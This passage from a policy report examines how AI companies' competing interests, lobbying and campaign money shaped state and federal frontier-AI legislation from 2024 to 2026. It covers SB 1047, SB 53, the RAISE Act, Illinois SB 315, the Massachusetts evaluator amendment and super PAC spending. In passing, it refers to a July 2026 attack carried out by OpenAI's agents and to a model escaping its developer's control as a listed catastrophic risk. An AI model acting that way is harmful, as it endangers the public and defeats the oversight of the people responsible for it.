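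| Andreessen Horowitz | Owns stakes in many start-ups and in larger developers such as xAI | Rules on development favor large companies and suppress open competition |
| Cohere | Adapts models for individual customers, so costs that apply to every model hurt it most | Its chief executive said in 2023 that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms |

Some of these interests conflict within a single firm. Nvidia has agreed to invest in Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to restrict Nvidia's exports. A safety law that helped Anthropic could raise the value of Nvidia's investment but reduce Nvidia's chip sales, which are worth far more to the company.

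In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic's interests are a reason not to let it set the pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down. It had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others toward better safety practices, but he admits that staying ahead also makes the whole field move faster.

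### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the best-known case against the labs. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would damage start-ups. In September 2026 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

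VandeHei and Allen quote his more specific objection to the November plan. He called the proposed requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models, and said they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The arithmetic supports him if a law applies to every developer. Suppose risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of it, and one with $100 million would pay 20 percent. Per-model costs would also hurt a company like Cohere. A lab with one main model might need one assessment, but a company that built 200 custom models would pay $20 million even if each assessment cost $100,000.

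Smaller developers also have reasons to worry about rules that exempt them. Many build on larger companies' open-weight models. If the law made those companies responsible for what other people did with their models, they might stop releasing the weights, and start-ups would have to pay for access to a closed model from one of the labs that had asked for the law. A regulator might also define safety by the largest labs' existing practices. A small company with a different kind of model could then have to pay for tests that reveal little about its real risks.

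### How well the replies hold up

Anthropic replies that it has supported laws that exempt small companies. California's 2025 safety law, for example, applies its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has also pointed out that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups, so it would lose business if regulation destroyed them.

In the example, a $500 million revenue threshold would cut the compliance cost for the company with $100 million in revenue from $20 million to zero. Cohere had about $240 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025, so it would have been exempt then. A company that had just crossed the threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.1 percent for the $20 billion company. The remaining burden would therefore fall mostly on growing, medium-sized developers, which is consistent with the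 research on compliance costs. Lawmakers could ease it by phasing in the duties.

Anthropic's 2026 testing proposal uses a computing threshold instead, which would exempt most small custom models but could cover a young company that spent heavily on computing before it had any revenue. Exemptions also leave safety gaps. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Broadening the exemptions to meet Sacks's objections would leave more of these models unregulated.

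Fixed costs give the largest labs little advantage over one another. No plausible audit fee would make Google or Meta give up AI, so Anthropic wouldn't take sales from them by making everyone pay for audits.

The proposed waiting period is different because it could preserve the current ranking of the leading companies. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor and each has to wait 75 days in every generation, Anthropic may stay three months ahead. The competitor would lose a chance to catch up by taking risks. This is the strongest commercial reason for suspicion, and it resembles the prediction that advertising limits would protect Marlboro's lead. But the wait would also hurt the leader, because the company with the best model gives up the most useful research assistant.

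A lab outside the agreement would gain on every lab inside it. If the rule delayed American labs by 75 days per generation, an unregulated Chinese lab that was 150 days behind could catch up after two generations. The actual delay should be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models. Berkowitz reports that Amodei accepts the basic point and says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Start-ups exempt from the rule would also gain on the leaders, so it is hard to describe this part of the plan as an attack on small companies.

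The labs also point to sacrifices they have already made. Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model for AI research during its first 14 days, a limit that doesn't apply to its competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also delayed some releases and put off the main training of its next model by six weeks. OpenAI paused training during 2026 and decided not to go public that year, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work it had to do.

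These choices partly meet Sacks's challenge, because a company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have no reason to make them. They still fall short of what Anthropic wants the law to require. Its voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it proposes for everyone. A company has a legitimate reason to do less alone, since a competitor could use the time to overtake it, but a shorter wait also sacrifices less and is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity. Delays may also benefit a company commercially if they prevent an accident shortly before it tries to sell its shares.

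### A private draft and a public promise

The best evidence against Anthropic is a draft federal bill that it circulated privately to a few congressional offices and that Politico published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

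*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that the company's business interests had won. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the draft put its June proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything it wanted, and that some of the ideas about pacing were too new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

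The draft's high bar for government action would have benefited every leading lab, so it doesn't fit the charge that Anthropic wants to crush its competitors. It looks more like the limits Philip Morris sought on the FDA's strongest powers, which protected all cigarette makers. It raises the concern that a firm that supports regulation will help pass a law that is too weak, almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

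Six weeks later Amodei took a stronger public position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that federal law should mainly be a floor and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. He gave up a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits, two of the benefits that make regulation attractive to large companies. Lawmakers will learn more from the next text Anthropic gives them, because an essay is easy to retract.

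Opponents' motives need the same test. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz fought a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, far more than most start-ups could spend. The firm argued that the bill would still hurt start-ups because large companies would stop releasing open-weight models. That fear was reasonable, and it would explain why the cost threshold didn't satisfy the firm. But Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Musk's xAI, which was large enough for the bill to cover, and Musk supported the bill.

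## How the AI companies' split affected legislation

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the California bill that Musk supported and Andreessen Horowitz fought. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Three states have since passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the Massachusetts Senate has approved a stricter proposal.

| Bill | Company positions | Key terms or changes | Result |
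|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Musk in favor; Anthropic leaned in favor after amendments; OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz against | Lost a planned enforcement agency and much of the state's power to act before harm occurred | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic in favor; other large developers took no formal position; trade associations against | Lost independent audits; top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million | Law since September 2025 |
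| New York RAISE Act | Andreessen Horowitz against; Anthropic criticized the first version, then welcomed the final one, as did OpenAI | Took over much of SB 53's wording; top fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million | Law since December 2025, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI wants other states to copy it; Anthropic favors stricter state laws | Requires yearly independent audits | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
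| Massachusetts proposal | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI and Google on the other side | Senate added outside evaluations at least every 120 days | Still in negotiation between the two houses |

The two California bills had the same author and reached the same governor a year apart, so they offer the best chance to see how much a company's support affected the outcome.

### Two bills by one author

With no federal law in place, SB 1047 would in practice have set a national standard, and much of the technology industry lobbied hard to stop it, according to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) writes that the bill would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training one of the expensive models it covered, to be able to shut the model down, and to assess its risks before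 release. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It objected mainly to a new state agency that would have written detailed guidance, backed by penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed those penalties. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Wiener said he believed the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The letter and Wiener's statement are direct evidence that a firm offering conditional support helped weaken a safety bill.

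In return, Anthropic gave Wiener only qualified support, writing that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. It liked that companies would have to publish safety plans, tell the truth about them and answer for their quality in lawsuits. It still worried that the state could set binding requirements for auditors and sue before a model had caused harm.

The opponents were less hesitant. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI argued that regulation belonged to the federal government, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. In a letter dated August 22, 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill. Some opposition came from Newsom's own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but wrote that the bill still had "substantial problems".

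In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and they reported in June 2025.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing center. In July 2025, he added disclosure requirements based on the experts' report. Here is how the final versions of the two bills compare:

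| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a safety framework of the company's own design, and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
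| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Top fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation |
| Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 |

The first bill would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

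SB 53 was stricter two months before it passed. In July the Assembly Privacy Committee added yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give a market for auditors time to develop. On September 5 legislators removed the audits. They also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) states that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

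Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later, and Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after his veto.

### What the endorsement added

Anthropic's support made little visible difference in the legislature. The Senate's final vote was 30–9 on SB 1047 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025) and 29–8 on SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the disclosure version of SB 53 cleared two Assembly committees, 10–0 and 11–1, before Anthropic endorsed it. Three days after the endorsement, a committee approved it 12–1. SB 53 did win 11 more votes on the Assembly floor than SB 1047 had, but it also required much less of companies.

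The main obstacle was the governor, and the strongest evidence about his decision concerns the bill's text. After the 2024 veto, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's staff hadn't raised his objections in time to change the bill. In 2025 his staff took part in the drafting, which gave Newsom much less reason to veto the result. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, testified on September 11 that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, as recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Neither Billen nor Wiener mentioned Anthropic's endorsement when they presented the bill.

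KQED reported at the time that Anthropic's support might help convince Newsom. That is plausible, since he could cite a leading California developer if others called the bill unworkable. But the endorsement followed largely from the bill's narrower text, so the two were not independent causes. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and described the new requirements as practices that it and several competitors already followed. With the narrower text, large companies that had openly opposed SB 1047 took no formal position on SB 53.

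Newsom would most likely have signed the September text without Anthropic. It's harder to tell whether Anthropic helped shape that text, because Billen didn't name the other parties to the negotiations.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't fully explain the different results either. SB 53 still covered only the largest models, and its new revenue threshold narrowed that coverage further, but it put a lighter burden on the companies it covered. Either Newsom cared more about that burden than his message suggested, or he thought limited coverage mattered less in a law that mostly required disclosure.

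OpenAI may have influenced one clause without endorsing the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they followed a comparable federal or European framework. The final bill let the state designate federal rules that companies could follow when reporting incidents. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but other companies and officials also wanted state and federal rules to match.

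### Associations that spoke for silent members

At the September hearing Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Their trade associations had just testified. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, while Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Google belonged to both CCIA and Chamber of Progress. The committee's register of positions lists Anthropic among more than 50 supporters, but no other leading AI developer on either side.

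Anthropic's support for the bill made it harder for legislators to take the associations' testimony as the view of the whole industry, which is the clearest benefit of the split in this case. Legislators still made concessions, and the associations kept opposing the bill after winning most of what they wanted.

One of the associations' remaining complaints was that the bill exempted small developers. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and quoting the governor's experts in support. A company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors would be expected to oppose the exemption, but Anthropic praised it, so the charge that Anthropic was using regulation to crush start-ups is weak for this bill. The associations may still have been right that exempting small developers left a gap in safety.

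### New York borrows California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53. Its first version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic didn't help it pass. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said that month that the bill seemed to allow multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which could hurt smaller companies.

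Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December and signed the bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The version published by the New York State Senate uses California's terms, including "frontier AI framework", and the same computing threshold. The top fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result, although a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz was already campaigning against one of the bill's sponsors.

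The matching wording shows that California's law influenced New York's. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and other developers could evidently accept, gave Hochul a milder alternative to the bill awaiting her signature. If Anthropic's support for SB 53 had any effect in New York, it probably made the RAISE Act weaker but easier for her to sign.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Ten months after California dropped its audit requirement, Illinois enacted one in SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

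The auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines and made the disclosures the law requires (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI now wants other states to adopt the Illinois standard, although in 2024 it argued that states should leave the subject to the federal government. The business groups that opposed Medicare similarly promoted rival plans once they could no longer stop it. With laws in force or on the way in three states, OpenAI could no longer expect to avoid state rules entirely, so a single moderate standard became more attractive.

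OpenAI's praise for the law shows that by 2026 one of the largest developers found a requirement acceptable that the California associations had resisted in 2025, though it doesn't show that OpenAI helped pass the law.

### Massachusetts and the outside evaluators

Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, has proposed three versions of an AI safety bill. The first, as described by the Massachusetts Legislature, resembled SB 1047 and would have required a "killswitch" for the riskiest models. A later version, *Senate No. 2630*, followed SB 53's wording. In July 2026 the Senate put a third version into an economic development bill, with an amendment that goes beyond any existing state law.

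That amendment, in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require three kinds of review:

- The company would publish its own report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days.
- Outside evaluators would judge those risks for themselves at least every 120 days.
- An auditor would check each year whether the company had complied with most of the law's other duties.

A company would undergo about three evaluations and one audit a year. The evaluators would get access to its most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would assess how far the models could automate AI research, state whether they disagreed with the company's own report, and publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them. They could also say that the company's plan was poor, whereas a compliance audit checks only whether the company followed it.

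Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as disagreeing with other large technology firms about the proposal. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people.

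The amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. OpenAI's warning is therefore more convincing about staff time than about legal delay, since the people who answer an evaluator's questions may also be the ones testing the next model. A company might also hold back a release to avoid a bad public report, but that would sometimes be the purpose of the law.

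The proposal lets companies pay their own evaluators until the state arranges other funding, a weakness that OpenAI didn't stress. The payment can't depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the amendment requires evaluators to disclose their funding and certify their independence to the attorney general, who may also rate their work.

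Both companies have lobbied the state's legislators, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At an October 2 Axios event that displayed Anthropic's logo, Finegold argued that states should act while Congress doesn't, as Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. But the earlier bills from Finegold, the proposal's main advocate, show that he wanted a safety law before this version existed, so his support didn't start with Anthropic. The company may have encouraged him to ask for more. The proposal resembles the outside testing that Amodei had called for in June, though the resemblance alone doesn't show who wrote it.

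The outcome is still open. The House had passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 without any AI provisions, and Governor Maura Healey hadn't asked for them either. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a joint text since July 30, and that the bill will die unless both houses pass one by January 5. The lead House negotiator has said that legislators may not finish all 12 of the bills then under negotiation.

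The companies' split could defeat the rule, because the House negotiators can avoid choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI by leaving the AI provisions out. They could also settle on a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, which would give OpenAI most of what it wants. If the evaluations survive, Anthropic's support will be a more likely cause than it was in California, because the governor and the House didn't initially want them and other large developers openly objected. Judging the cause would still depend partly on the negotiators' explanations, since they are also bargaining over housing and business programs in the same bill.

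### The fight over preemption

Opponents of state AI laws tried to get Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen most state AI regulation for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the freeze, while several of the company's larger competitors wanted relief from state laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

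The lopsided vote exaggerates how unpopular the freeze was. Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made the decisive break when she abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with him. She said it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the freeze. These officials were defending their states' laws, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to them than to Anthropic. Amodei's opposition showed that the industry was divided, but the freeze would probably have failed even without it.

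Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

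Preemption gives supporters of regulation the advantage that opponents usually have in Congress. The state laws were already in place, so the companies that wanted to remove them needed a majority at every stage.

#### A bargain between the parties

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose federal duties on AI developers and limit state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. In WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026), Trahan responds to critics, including fellow Democrats, who thought the bill too weak to restrain the companies.

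On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the most capable models. Its main duties for the largest developers included publishing safety frameworks and undergoing independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In return, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. That clause would probably have blocked the Massachusetts evaluations, which the state Senate approved the next day.

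Trahan changed the bargain on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of the next Congress. Under her revised outline, the federal law would only set minimum standards that states could exceed. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. The bill expires when the new Congress begins in January, but the sponsors can reintroduce it.

The election and the earlier criticism from Democrats explain this change better than pressure from any company does. Republicans were about to lose the majority that had given preemption its best chance. Amodei also called for a federal floor, but not until November 30, after Trahan had moved to one. Since at least February, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless it came with stronger federal safeguards, so its position was compatible with either version of the bill.

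#### CCIA's campaign

CCIA has pushed most persistently for a single national standard. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. In the same analysis, the economist found that only 131 of that year's state AI bills, just over one in ten, became law.

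The association also fights state bills one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that the bill would add to a fragmented set of rules, but he signed it. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA wasn't among them.

The group's campaign doesn't show what each member wants. Google takes no explicit position on preemption in its own policy plan, so lawmakers will have to ask the company whether it would accept a federal floor.

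### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's influence on Congress would have been easiest to see if lawmakers had adopted its leaked draft bill. The draft's threshold of deaths and damage closely matched the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 uses the threshold to determine which risks a company has to assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could block a model.

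Under the draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and periodically tested each company's models. If they found an imminent danger of the listed kinds, they would have had 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that it could have prevented stronger rules. The objection is serious because a bill from the developer best known for wanting regulation shows legislators how little they can ask for. The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's work in Massachusetts. In the summer the company had praised the strictest state proposal in the country, and by October it was offering Congress a bill that would have overridden some state AI laws.

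Anthropic's defenders can point out that a draft for a Republican Congress was bound to be more cautious than a bill for Massachusetts. Cimino, its chief federal lobbyist, also wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation. Amodei later accepted some of the criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said in December that he hadn't read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

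Anthropic promised a revision within days in response to the backlash, Stanciuc reported. There is no sign that the draft changed the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsor moved in the opposite direction by letting stronger state laws stand.

### Other explanations for the laws

The safety incidents of 2026 can't explain the first two state laws, because California and New York acted in 2025. Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session in May, so they had probably settled on audits before the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The Massachusetts Senate voted that same month, and news of the attack could have helped the amendment, but Finegold had been working on such a law for much longer. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, before the attack. The incidents more likely strengthened existing demands for regulation, especially in the fall debate over the companies'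 pace.

Public opinion favored regulation throughout. Polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supports stricter rules, found that most Californians also backed SB 1047. This support helps explain why legislators kept trying after the veto, and why bills passed both houses by wide margins even when most large developers opposed them. It can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other, because public opinion was much the same in 2024 and 2025.

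Individual officials account for more of the outcome than the companies' split does. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, within months of his defeat, and Newsom's experts gave him a basis for signing it. Wiener's office described the bill as putting into law voluntary promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Those promises may have mattered as much as Anthropic's endorsement, because companies that had made them could hardly call the same steps impossible.

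Advocacy groups pushed for legislation more persistently than one company could. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and unions, parents' groups and the University of California joined them. Most of these groups had nothing to sell, so legislators could cite their support without seeming to favor one developer over another. In October 2026, advocates also got Anthropic, the supporting firm, to reconsider a bill that it had been showing privately to the same congressional offices they were trying to persuade.

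## Campaign money on both sides of AI regulation

Some of the people who disagreed over these bills also paid for rival election campaigns. The fund Leading the Future began in August 2025, after Anthropic had started supporting state AI laws. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade association opposed SB 53, doubted that the fund would exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted those laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Public First followed a few months later to counter Leading the Future.

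### Two networks

Each network has a super PAC that supports Democrats, another that supports Republicans, and a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Two trackers compile their federal filings. The writer Molly White runs one, which includes Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, runs the other, the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Both count independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising and other efforts to elect or defeat a candidate, made without coordinating with a campaign.

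| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One federal AI policy that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards for AI |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Raised, by the group's own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million before Anthropic's July gift |
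| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | About $30 million by September 30 |
| Independent expenditures by early December | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The groups' own totals come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The $30 million for Public First excludes transfers among its own super PACs because including them would count the same dollars twice.

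Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, says the group supports candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He told CNBC that getting the rules right was urgent because the technology is young but spreading fast. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a harsher aim of punishing lawmakers who push state rules. Public First has critics too. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, some suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business.

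### Who gave the money

Four people gave more than 90% of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The trackers don't list OpenAI itself as a donor.

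*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, twice what they had given, but in June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He regretted that the group had become a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

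Brockman also signed OpenAI's November call for limits on how capable AI becomes. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a person can want firm federal limits and no state laws. The couple donated 14 months before that call, so the money is weak evidence of what Brockman wants now.

On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of about $2.2 million, according to Transformer. The super PAC's smaller donors included a Google DeepMind employee, who gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee, who gave $5,000. The super PACs in the Public First network got most of their money, about $24 million, from the non-profit Public First Action.

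#### What Anthropic's restriction covers

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, on the condition that the money not be used for elections. The restriction on the first gift, quoted in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, bars using it to "influence federal elections". The non-profit can spend the money on lobbying and public education but can't pass it to a super PAC that supports a candidate.

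If Public First Action kept to those terms, the $24 million it sent to its super PACs came from other donors, whose names are not public. Earlier in the campaign, when the sum was at least $5.5 million, Transformer reasoned the same way and argued that AI safety groups should disclose more.

The restriction still leaves Anthropic with some indirect influence on elections. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on lobbying and half on elections. If Anthropic then pays for the lobbying, the group can spend all $20 million on elections. Anthropic's gifts may therefore have allowed Public First to run more election advertisements, even though Anthropic did not pay for them.

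The Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment on the reporting.

#### Promises, donations and spending

Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. Their filings for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The difference could be donations to non-profits, which the filings don't include, or pledges that donors hadn't yet paid.

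Reported spending can also mislead because it can include transfers. By the end of March the network's lead committee had reported spending $24.4 million, but Transformer shows that $20 million of this was transfers to Think Big and American Mission. The committee hadn't yet made any independent expenditures.

### Meta's state committees

Meta built its own campaign organization and focused it on the states, where legislators have passed the main laws on frontier AI. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker last updated in June, lists four Meta committees. Forge the Future worked on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow worked on state races in Illinois. American Tech Excellence had $45 million and META California had $20 million, but both were dormant.

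The four committees together had spent $1.9 million by then, about 3 percent of the money in the two dormant ones. Adding Meta's $65 million to the industry's campaign spending would therefore greatly overstate how much campaigning voters saw. Trackers that cover only federal races leave these committees out, although the money could matter more in state races, which are usually much cheaper.

### The New York primary

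Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who used to work for the software company Palantir, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up, and Leading the Future made him its main target. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the group had put $1.2 million into the race by mid-February, four months before the Democratic primary. Common Dreams reports that Think Big called his legislation "ideological".

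Early on, neither side could show that its advertisements were working. When the two networks had spent $2.55 million, each gave Transformer a poll. Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3 million in support of Bores by early June, according to Transformer, whose later count put the total at $15 million. The committee therefore spent about $12 million in the last three weeks. By early June, Anthropic employees had also given $186,000 directly to his campaign, Google employees $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500. The OpenAI employees were supporting a candidate whom their president's money was being used to defeat.

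Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because they cover different groups:

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed (two networks) | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $21.4 million |
| Transformer (two networks) | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | $23.2 million |
| Rogelberg (all AI groups) | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

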